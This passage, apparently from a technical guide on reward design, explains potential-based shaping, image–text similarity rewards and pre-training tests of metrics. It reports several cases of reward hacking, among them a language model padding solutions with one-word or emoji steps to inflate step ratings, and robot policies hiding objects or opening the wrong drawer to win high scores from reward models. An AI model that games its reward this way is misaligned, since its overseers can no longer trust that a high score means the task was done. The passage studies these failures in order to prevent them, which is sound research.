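γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

After N steps the extra reward totals γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero if the agent acts forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the episode ends, the designer makes the first term zero by setting the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, the extra reward comes to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total reward changes by that same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A policy that was 0.05 short of the best is still 0.05 short, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

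By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the shaped reward and the original are unhackable with respect to each other, because no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other.

The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reward is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Moving from a similarity of 0.5 to 0.9 and back then gives a total discounted reward of 0.4 − 0.99 · 0.4 = 0.004. The gain is small, but the agent can collect it on every round trip.

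Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that an extra reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer assumes more about the environment. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the total extra reward around some loop of states is positive, then in some environments the agent does best by going round the loop forever. If the total is negative, it can deter an agent that has to make a round trip, say to fetch a key. If the total is zero around every loop, the extra reward between two states adds up to the same amount by every route, so the total from a fixed starting state can serve as Φ.

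In a single known environment, bonuses that aren't potential-based can also be harmless. If the bonus for a forward step in Klassen's row is 0.5 instead of 3, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of −1.5, and riding straight to the goal remains the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer has to know how the environment works to use these other changes safely, while potential-based bonuses are safe without that knowledge.

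### Hovering next to the goal

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent is in a state whose similarity to the goal is 0.9. It can stay there forever, or it can reach the goal on its next step, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

If the reward for each step near the goal is the similarity itself, an agent that hovers forever at similarity 0.9 gets a return of 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.9 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90, with a discount factor of 0.99. Finishing gives a return of 1. Hovering at any similarity above 0.01 would give a higher return than finishing, so a better similarity measure would not solve the problem.

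Under the potential form, each step of hovering gives a reward of 0.99 · 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009, which adds up to −0.9. Finishing gives an extra reward of 0.99 · 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, plus 1 for reaching the goal, for a total of 0.1.

| Reward | Hover forever | Finish now |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0 | 1 |
| Goal, and similarity at every other step | 90 | 1 |
| Goal, and similarity minus 1 at every other step | −10 | 1 |
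| Goal, and the potential form | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The potential form keeps the gap of 1 between finishing and hovering that the goal reward alone would give.

Subtracting 1 from the similarity, as in the third row, also makes hovering unattractive, but it creates an incentive to end the episode by any means. If an agent needs 50 steps to reach the goal and has an average similarity of about 0.5 along the way, its discounted penalties total roughly 20, while the discounted goal reward is only 0.6. Crashing into a wall is the better policy if it ends the episode at once with a reward of 0. Unlike a constant added once to every output's score, a constant added at every step can change which policy is best when the agent can influence the number of steps.

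### Why the potential must be zero at the end

A similarity function will normally give the goal a score of about 1, so the designer has to override that score. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what can happen otherwise, in which an agent can end the episode in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

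The problem is the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which remains after the other terms cancel and depends on where the agent ends up. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no extra reward on the last step, but found that this only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the second-to-last state then fails to cancel. Setting the final potential to 0 removes the term. An agent that has climbed from a similarity of 0 to 0.9 has received extra reward along the way, and a negative extra reward on the last step cancels it.

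The rule applies however an episode ends, including at a time limit. Suppose the designer multiplies the similarity by 10 to strengthen the signal, so that the state next to the goal has a potential of 9. Finishing now earns −9 + 1 = −8. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the goal but not when time runs out, hovering for N steps until the limit earns 9 · 0.99ᴺ − 9. That is more than −8 if N is at most 218, so the agent hovers. If the potential is also 0 at the time limit, hovering earns −9, so finishing is better again. The state the agent is in when time runs out can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

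### When similarity is the only reward

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the designer's original reward. If there is no original reward, every policy's total reward under the potential form is exactly −Φ(s₀). In the example, hovering, finishing and wandering off would all score −0.9. Because every policy scores the same, this reward can't be hacked, but it also gives training nothing to optimise.

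The designer therefore needs a separate reward for success. It could come from a program that checks whether the task is done, or from a threshold, such as a reward of 1 when the similarity exceeds 0.95. With a threshold, the best policy is the one that gets above 0.95 fastest, whether or not the task is done. Potential-based shaping removes only the errors that come from rewarding closeness repeatedly, so if a camera image of the wrong object scores 0.96, the agent still has an incentive to seek out that object.

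### How much shaping speeds up learning

The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes to find the best policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that the potential acts like a change to the learner's starting estimates. Q-learning keeps a table of these estimates, called Q-values, which predict the future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that doesn't, but whose Q-values all start higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make identical updates. Their Q-values continue to differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the two learners also behave identically under nearly all common rules for choosing actions.

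A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which experience can correct. A poor guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites results showing that when an agent must reach a goal and its starting values are too low, the number of steps it takes to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Starting values that are too high avoid this in deterministic environments.

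The ideal potential of a state is the reward that the best policy would earn from that state onward. Ng and colleagues tested approximations on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and the agent moved as intended 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second task, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Closeness to the goal would have been a poor measure of progress there, so they based the potential on how many flags the agent had collected. They report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time. A similarity score will help to the extent that it also reflects how much of the task remains.

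The benefit also depends on the training algorithm. In its basic form, GRPO gives each attempt one total reward. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so correct shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Without discounting, the shaping therefore has no effect. It can help only algorithms that assign credit to individual steps, such as Q-learning or methods with a network that predicts future reward.

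### Walls between the agent and the goal

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied agents that receive a reward of 1 if they end an episode at the goal, and otherwise the negative of their final distance from it. Since the agent collects this reward only once, hovering near the goal earns nothing extra, and the agent must still reach the goal to get the highest reward. Training can still get stuck where every small change in behaviour increases the final distance.

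In one experiment, an agent had 50 steps to reach a goal in a maze, knowing only its own coordinates and the goal's. With the distance reward, it learned to go to the end of a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. Two methods that used only the reward for success rarely reached the goal either.

Trott and colleagues' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. Each attempt is rewarded for ending close to the goal and far from where the other attempt ended, so both earn less if they end in the same dead end. The method also usually leaves the closer attempt out of the update unless it reached the goal, so that training doesn't reinforce the dead end. Once the agent reliably succeeds, only the reward for success remains. The agent solved the maze in all five runs, and so did a simulated four-legged robot in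 a U-shaped maze. The method requires complete episodes and control over where they start.

The potential form doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the agent at similarity 0.9 is behind a wall, and the way round takes 20 steps and passes through a state at similarity 0.5. The full detour returns 0.83 − 0.9 = −0.07 and staying put returns −0.9, so the detour is the better policy. But by the time the similarity has dropped to 0.5, the agent has lost more than 0.4, and until it has reached the goal at least once, it has no evidence that accepting this loss leads to a higher return. A potential based on the length of the route through the maze would remove the trap, but similarity to a picture of the goal doesn't contain that information.

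### Paying for a translation word by word

A text generator also acts in steps, since each word changes the state, which is the text so far. Most work on translation pays BLEU once, for the finished sentence, as *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) does. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, instead paid for each word as the model produced it. If R(t) is the score of the first t words, word t earns

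R(t) − R(t − 1)

Each step's reward is the change in the text's score. Since an empty text scores 0, these rewards add up to the score of the complete sentence. This is potential-based shaping without discounting. The potential is the score of the unfinished text and drops to 0 when the sentence is complete. The last step's reward also includes the complete sentence's score.

The table shows the rewards for "The train was two hours early because of snow" when the reference has "late" instead of "early". The scores are unsmoothed BLEU, so they are zero until a run of four words matches the reference.

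| Text up to | BLEU so far | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| was | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| two | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| hours | 0.449 | 0.162 |
| early | 0.461 | 0.012 |
| because | 0.484 | 0.023 |
| of | 0.525 | 0.041 |
| snow | 0.597 | 0.072 |

The per-word rewards sum to 0.597, the BLEU of the whole sentence. They also show roughly where the mistake is, since "early" gets 0.012 and "late" would have gotten 0.157. The wrong word still gets a positive reward because lengthening the text reduces the brevity penalty by more than the error reduces precision. Dividing the credit among words doesn't change the total, so it makes BLEU neither easier nor harder to game.

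Rewarding the model with the partial score itself at every word would encourage the equivalent of hovering. A perfect translation would receive a total reward of 3.98. Adding a second "snow" at the end would lower its BLEU from 1 to 0.88 but raise the total to 4.86, so the model could keep increasing its reward by never ending the sentence.

Bahdanau and colleagues used these rewards to train a critic, a network that predicts the score still to come after each word. The critic can take the reference as input because the critic is needed only in training. With word-by-word rewards, the system reached a BLEU of 23.16 on validation data, compared with 22.61 when it received the whole score at the end. The difference is modest, as expected from a change that affects only how fast and reliably the model learns.

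### Reasoning steps that earn reward without helping

Rewarding each step of a mathematical solution has led language models to behavior equivalent to the bicycle's circles. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, plus a rating between 0 and 1 for the correctness of each step, produced by a separate network. The ratings aren't a similarity reward, but they add up in the same way.

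The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. One solution began with "Understand pattern", rated 0.98, and "Find known numbers", rated 0.97, and earned a total reward of 146.42. Each step could earn at most 1, so the solution had over 140 steps.

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's rating and sets anything above zero to zero, so no step can receive a positive reward. Delta gives each step its own rating minus the next step's, so all but the first step's rating cancel in the total. Delta isn't exactly the potential form, since a good first step still adds to the total, but extra steps no longer raise it. The table shows the share of problems solved on MATH, a standard benchmark.

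| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| With step ratings | 11.16% |
| With step ratings, Clip | 30.30% |
| With step ratings, Delta | 30.68% |
| With step ratings, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The result for plain step ratings comes from the first of five passes over the data, because accuracy fell further in later passes. Delta avoided the drop in accuracy but beat the correct-answer reward by only 0.1 points, while the combination beat it by 0.9. For this model, careful shaping helped mainly by preventing harm. Penalising length was not a reliable substitute, because when Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated text, the padded version could still earn the higher reward despite a fixed penalty per step.

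Others have seen the same pattern and changed how the step rewards combine. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), two kinds of step reward rose quickly while the outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell, and a reward that ties each step to the final outcome avoided this. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that adding up step rewards is a main cause of such gaming, and that valuing a solution by its lowest-rated remaining step substantially reduces it. Adding extra steps can't raise that minimum. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) has the rating model flag circular reasoning and deducts 0.3 if the answer is also wrong. That works only when the rating model detects the repetition, whereas step rewards that cancel when summed remove the gain from padding even if it goes undetected.

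## Using image–text similarity to reward agents

Rewarding an agent for getting close to a goal requires measuring how close it is. A simulator can calculate the distance between a robot arm and a cup, but there is no obvious formula for how close a humanoid is to kneeling. Researchers have therefore used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They describe the goal in a sentence and reward the agent when camera images match it. This method taught a simulated humanoid several poses, but in longer tasks agents earned the reward without following their instructions. Many robotics researchers now use models that detect success or estimate progress instead, but policies have learned to exploit those too.

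### A humanoid trained from one sentence

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) uses the simplest version of this reward. After each step, the simulator renders the scene and CLIP embeds the image. The agent receives CLIPScore without the scaling, which is the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the embedding of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

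Hovering near the goal isn't a problem here because the task is to hold a pose. The researchers tried eight poses and used the first prompt they wrote for each.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

One of the paper's authors rated 100 attempts per pose, counting an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The paper acknowledges that this procedure is basic and may be biased. The attempts came from the version of each policy with the highest CLIP reward, so severe gaming on the five successful poses would probably have shown up.

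Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. The robot may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round.

The method also needed realistic images and a large model. In mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to climb a hill, training failed with the usual plain drawing and succeeded once the researchers added realistic textures. For kneeling, more realistic colors raised the success rate from 36% to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. The robot learned to kneel with only the largest of four CLIP models, and its success rate with the other three was 0%.

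Another task, balancing a pole on a cart, shows how a test can make a reward look better than it is. The episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward per step would teach the agent to balance, even if CLIP's scores were meaningless. The researchers removed the rule that ends the episode before testing.

### Correcting for a neutral description

The similarity between an image and a sentence also depends on things unrelated to the goal, such as the background. The goal-baseline correction reduces their influence with a second sentence that describes a neutral state, here "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the neutral sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through g and b. The reward is

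R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 0, the reward is the plain cosine similarity. With α at 1, only the image's position along the line counts, and that depends only on s·g − s·b, or how much better the image matches the goal than the neutral sentence.

Suppose the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other.

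| Image | Similarity to goal | Similarity to neutral | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling robot, poor view | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Standing robot, clear view | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

Plain similarity ranks the standing robot higher because the clear view matches any sentence about a robot better. The correction reverses the order.

The line between two sentences may leave out something important, so Rocamonde and colleagues make α adjustable. For kneeling, most intermediate values of α brought the reward closer to human labels than 0 or 1 did. But the results for the eight poses come from the plain reward, and the correction did not help with the three poses that had failed. The correction can only emphasize differences that CLIP already represents.

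### Paying once and ending the episode

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned CLIP similarity into a yes-or-no reward. Their program compares the image with the goal sentence and with sentences for other goals in the same environment, then computes

p = exp(cos(image, goal) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(image, goal′) / τ)

where the sum runs over all the goals and τ controls how sharply p responds to differences. If p exceeds a threshold, the agent receives 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives 0. For example, if τ is 0.01 and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its goal and 0.25 to three others, p is 0.98. If the other similarities are 0.29, p is only 0.48.

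As with the goal-baseline correction, anything that raises all the similarities equally has no effect. Ending the episode also stops the agent from collecting reward by hovering near the goal.

Agents trained this way learned to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. True success rose with the reward. CLIP's errors left a gap between the two, but Baumli and colleagues saw no gaming within their training budget.

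On the phone, prompts like "Screenshot of Gmail on Android" worked better than prompts like "Open Gmail", perhaps because web captions usually describe what an image shows. Because CLIP can read text in images, a computer-using agent that can type might also raise the similarity by entering the app's name in a search box, without opening the app. A designer can test for this before training by scoring screenshots that show the app's name in a search box.

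### Why agents seek out false positives

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results in three games with long tasks. The researchers fine-tuned versions of CLIP and a related video model on recordings of expert play, then used them to reward agents for following written instructions. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned reward even for falling off cliffs.

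A false positive is a reward for behavior that doesn't fulfil the instruction, and a false negative is a missing reward for behavior that does. After a false negative, the agent doesn't learn from that success, but it can still learn from others that are rewarded. A false positive trains the agent to repeat the wrong behavior, which leaves it less time to discover the right one.

The wrong behavior is also often easier. With a discount factor of 0.99, a false reward of 1 that takes 20 steps to reach is worth 0.82 at the start, while a deserved reward of 1 that takes 100 steps is worth 0.37. So the agent does better by going for the false reward, even if it can collect that reward only once.

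Huang and colleagues compared false negatives with false positives by starting with a reward that identified every subgoal correctly, then introducing errors. The false-negative version left out some of the subgoal rewards. The false-positive version kept them all but added a one-off reward of 0.1 at a share of the locations on the map. False positives hurt learning more, but the two kinds of error may not have been equally large. On a map with 1,000 locations and ten subgoals, for example, false rewards at 10% of the locations add up to 10, while leaving out 10% of the subgoal rewards subtracts only 1. The researchers also acknowledge that rewards were extremely sparse in their games, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

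Several differences could explain why Baumli and colleagues saw no gaming. Their goals were short, a single image could usually show whether the agent had reached them, and a false positive could give the agent a reward only once per episode. In the games, the agent had to carry out a sequence of instructions and could keep earning similarity reward for each one until it reached a cap.

### Order, negation and unfinished tasks

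Huang and colleagues also took matching pairs of recordings and instructions and altered either the recording or the instruction so that they no longer agreed. They reversed recordings, negated instructions, swapped the order of two tasks, or cut one task out. The altered pairs kept high similarity scores, although the researchers had used pairs like these as wrong answers when training the models.

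Cosine similarity compares one embedding of the whole recording with one embedding of the whole instruction. If a network averaged the embeddings of the separate steps, the result would not depend on their order, because a + b equals b + a. Real networks can represent order, but they can achieve low loss in CLIP's contrastive training largely without doing so.

Averaging would also give credit for unfinished work. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the tool, then fix the machine", and the two steps have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average points along (0.71, 0.71), so an agent that picks up the tool and stops already scores 0.71.

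Negation is difficult because "do not open the door" shares most of its words and its topic with "open the door", and captions rarely mention what an image doesn't show.

### Stricter rewards

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, BiMI, gives a single reward per instruction, and only when the similarity exceeds a high threshold. It also pays less for instructions that the model recognizes too often. If f is the share of time steps in recent attempts at which the similarity exceeded the threshold for an instruction, the reward is

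max(1 − f, 0) when the similarity exceeds the threshold, and 0 otherwise

An instruction that the model seems to recognize 30% of the time gives a reward of 0.7. The table shows the results for a model that scores single frames. The novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
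| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Similarity with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, agents did worse with plain similarity as an added reward than without it. BiMI turned it into a useful reward in Montezuma's Revenge and in Minigrid, where the agent has to visit objects in a given order. In Minigrid, though, the novelty bonus alone did nearly as well as the full combination. In Crafter, a survival game, every version with similarity did worse than the game's own reward. The researchers blame this on the fixed list of instructions, which didn't cover events such as a zombie attack.

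The threshold also protects against false positives less than it seems to. Huang and colleagues set it using only recordings that match their instructions, which limits how often the reward misses a success. It blocks false positives only if they score below it, and the altered pairs scored high.

### Correcting the similarity with real successes

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks from Meta-World, a standard test set. When similarity was the only reward in a door-opening task, the arm moved to where the gripper would be once the door was open, without touching the handle. The final image looked partly right, and the arm stayed there.

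FuRL combines a reward of 1 for real success with a small similarity reward, weighted at 0.05. It leaves the vision-language model unchanged and trains two small networks that adjust its embeddings. If p is an image from a successful attempt and n is one from a failed attempt, the training loss is

max(0, r(n) − r(p) + δ)

where r is the similarity reward and δ is a margin. The loss is zero only when the successful image scores higher by at least δ. The same rule ranks later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones.

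This needs at least one success, and an arm stuck beside the door will never succeed. FuRL therefore trains a second agent on the success reward alone and has the two agents take turns controlling the arm within an attempt. Until one of them succeeds, FuRL ranks images by how close they are to a picture of the goal.

| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Success reward only | 37% |
| Similarity only | 0% |
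| Success reward and similarity | 28% |
| Both, with two agents taking turns | 54% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Adding uncorrected similarity to the success reward made the agent perform worse than the success reward alone. An agent trained only on similarity solved no tasks, even with the goal-baseline correction. FuRL failed completely at inserting a peg and at moving an object to a target, both of which require the arm to grasp something first. It also needs a reliable signal of success, so it can speed up learning on a task that already has a reward but can't replace that reward.

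### From cosine similarity to judgments of progress

Cosine rewards are still used, mainly as a fast supplement to other rewards. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) adds CLIP similarity to handmade rewards for simulated robots, with a penalty for images that resemble the starting state. Scoring an image takes about 5 milliseconds, while having a model describe it takes 2 seconds. In a small test, the score rose between successive stages of a task 72% of the time.

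Their formula includes a bonus near the goal that isn't potential-based. With the default settings, an agent that stays at a closeness score of 0.9 would collect a bonus of 0.44 at every step. The handmade rewards may outweigh this bonus, but a designer who copies the formula should check whether the agent hovers near the goal to collect it.

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to compare each scene in simulated driving with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. Fixed descriptions can't capture how a situation develops, so a larger model also assesses the risk over several frames. It runs only when a detector finds something critical, such as a pedestrian, because calling it for every frame would be too slow.

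For robot arms, recent papers mostly use models that take a video as input and estimate the robot's progress or classify whether it succeeded. These models can use several frames, but they also produce false positives. According to *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and only 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as instructed. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward for a nut-assembly task rose during training although the robot never completed it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction can change the score of the same attempt.

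*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a model's progress scores as the only reward. Robots trained on GPT-5's scores succeeded at least 50% of the time on seven tasks, and those trained on Gemini 3 Pro's scores did so on five. Many of the failed policies had learned to get high scores without solving the task, for example by moving the gripper so that it hid an object, which the model mistook for lifting. The researchers reviewed failures and attributed 42% of those under GPT-5 to the model perceiving a success that hadn't happened. Newer general models may make fewer such errors.

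Their own model, SOLE-R1, reached 50% on 24 tasks. They trained it to describe what had changed in the video before giving a score, and the training data included failed attempts made by inserting random actions into expert demonstrations. When they left out those attempts, gaming increased substantially because the model scored states too highly when they only looked close to the goal. When they included them, most remaining task failures came from scores that stayed too low to guide learning, for instance because the model could miss the brief moment when the gripper touched an object.

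A simpler precaution is to require higher confidence before counting an attempt as a success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked whether a robot had succeeded answered "yes" too often. Requiring the probability of "yes" to exceed 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A policy can also exploit a reward while its success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the success probability from Robometer, a model built to score robot videos, as the reward. They also measured how often the robot failed by opening the upper drawer instead. The table compares Robometer with a reward for true completion, both in simulation and on a real robot running the policies trained in simulation.

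| Reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, redrawn images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Someone who tracked only the success rate would have considered the Robometer run a success. The real-robot figures come from 120 trials per row, so they are less precise than the simulated ones, but they show the same pattern.

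Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining attempts, most of which achieved little, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. Both groups would grow because they score higher than the remaining attempts, so wrong-drawer attempts can become more common even though they score slightly lower than successes.

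Luo and colleagues saw the same effect with RoboReward-8B, another model made for scoring robots, and in some smaller experiments with LIV, a cosine-similarity model. To fix this, they use the simulator after each attempt to return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and redraw the frames, which Robometer then scores. The upper drawer now appears untouched, so opening it earns no reward. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved did not work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Redrawing requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policies kept their advantage on the real robot.

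## Testing a metric before training on it

Human ratings rarely cover the strange outputs that training can produce, so a designer can write such outputs by hand and score them with the metric before training starts. The tests below begin with worthless outputs, continue with subtle errors and human references, and end with the model's highest-scoring samples. The early tests take almost no effort, and if the metric clearly fails one, the later tests are unnecessary.

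The tests should use the exact program that will compute the reward. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored the same English–Chinese translations with two versions of the COMET software and got 0.862 with the current one and 0.911 with an outdated one. Running the network with 8-bit numbers raised English–German scores from 0.822 to 0.852 but cut the share of system pairs that COMET ranked as people did from 88.5% to 38.5%. Using 16-bit numbers made no meaningful difference. A developer who compresses a metric to speed up training may train on a much worse reward than the one they tested.

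### Outputs that should fail

The designer takes a few hundred prompts with references, writes the following outputs for each, and scores them alongside the current policy's own outputs.

| Output | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The metric does not penalise missing content |
| The same sentence for every prompt | The policy can earn reward without using the prompt |
| A copy of the input | The policy can earn reward without doing the task |
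| The reference with its words shuffled | Grammar and word order hardly count |
| The reference written twice | Repetition is free |
| The reference followed by irrelevant text | Padding is free |

The outputs made from the reference should score clearly below the reference itself. The others should score far below the policy's average.

Zouhar and colleagues ran some of these tests on the 2022 version of COMET.

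| Output | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real system's translation | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Nothing | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| An unrelated sentence, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.347 |

On average, COMET scores real translations higher than empty outputs. Even a score of 0.35 for an empty output does no harm under GRPO as long as real translations of the same sentence score higher. But for six of 2,075 English–Chinese sentences, the empty output scored higher than the real translation, and in such a group training would reinforce writing nothing. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score of empty outputs to 0.

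They recommend the same for outputs in the wrong language. When the task was to translate into Russian, a Ukrainian translation scored 0.797, compared with 0.853 for the Russian one and 0.463 for an unrelated Russian sentence. This case is worth adding to the list when training a multilingual policy.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied similar tests to two reward models that judge summaries of forum posts without a reference. The smaller model scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice in 84.6% of cases, but the larger one did so in only 58.4%. The larger model did better when the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that told embarrassing stories without asking for advice. It scored the version with the question higher in about 26% of cases, compared with 66% for the smaller model. Two sizes of the same kind of model had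 different weaknesses, so a designer needs to repeat the tests after every change to a trained metric.

Copying the input is not always a fair test of a metric, because a copy can deserve a high score. When people rated summaries of news articles, they gave the first three sentences of the article an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the human-written reference summaries 5.54.

### When a constant output wins

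A low score for one badly chosen constant output is weak evidence that other constant outputs would also score low, so the designer should search for one that scores high. The candidates can be references from the training data and samples from the policy. Scoring 1,000 candidates against 500 references takes 500,000 calls to the metric, which is easy for BLEU and feasible for most trained metrics.

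Given this result, a metric is unsuitable for training if a constant output scores higher than the current policy's average. The policy would then score higher if it ignored its prompts and always gave that output. The policy can also learn a constant output easily in training, because every prompt reinforces the same text, while good answers differ from prompt to prompt.

Caglayan and colleagues found cases where the rule would apply. In Japanese image captioning, using the sentence "A person who is skiing stands" for every photograph scored 16.3 BLEU. A system that translated English captions into Japanese scored 12.7, so the rule would forbid training that system on BLEU. A system trained directly on Japanese captions scored 38.5 and would pass. In English, the best constant sentence, chosen by BLEU, had a CIDEr of only 0.07, compared with 1.06 for a real system. A search using CIDEr might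 find a higher-scoring sentence.

The rule can also reject a usable metric. COMET's hub text scores higher than a weak translation model's output, yet developers have trained on COMET without a collapse. This is probably because a policy is far less likely to write that hub text than to write the hotel review that BLEURT scores highly. A designer who wants to use a metric that fails the test should check how likely the policy is to produce the constant text, and add a second metric that gives that text a low score.

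### Small edits that ruin the meaning

To test a metric, the designer takes good outputs and changes one detail in each, such as a name, a number or a negation. The designer should also make a second set of edits that are about as large but harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym. A useful metric penalises the harmful edits more.

The size of the change in score matters as well as its direction. If a wrong number lowers the score by 0.01 and ordinary differences in wording move it by 0.05, wording will usually determine which samples GRPO reinforces. Ties should be counted separately, as in the paired artifact test for images.

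The edits should also include both longer and shorter versions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people edited summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary shorter, the larger reward model gave the improved version the higher score less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three quarters of the time.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested translation metrics the opposite way, keeping the output fixed and damaging the reference. Their benchmark covers 705 English passages with translations into German, Chinese and Korean. The table shows how two strong trained metrics, XCOMET and Google's MetricX, responded. They use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

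| Change to the reference | XCOMET, average drop | XCOMET, score rose | MetricX, average drop | MetricX, score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.326 | 2% | 8.10 | 1% |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 0.123 | 3% | 7.23 | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | 0.073 | 7% | 1.16 | 4% |
| Names swapped | 0.060 | 27% | 1.18 | 23% |

Reversing a negation lowered the XCOMET score less than a quarter as much as adding typos did, although typos leave the meaning intact. The comparison isn't quite even, because the typos affected 30% to 90% of the reference.

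The most striking result is that about one passage in four scored higher after names were swapped. At the lightest level of swapping, the share was 38% for XCOMET and 30% for MetricX. However, the swaps seem to have changed more than names. The character-overlap score chrF rose by 43 points on average, and replacing a name in the reference could hardly cause that. One printed example also rewords the rest of the German sentence. The wording of the altered references was apparently closer to that of the outputs, which would raise scores whether or not a metric is sensitive to names. A designer can avoid this problem by changing only the name in the output.

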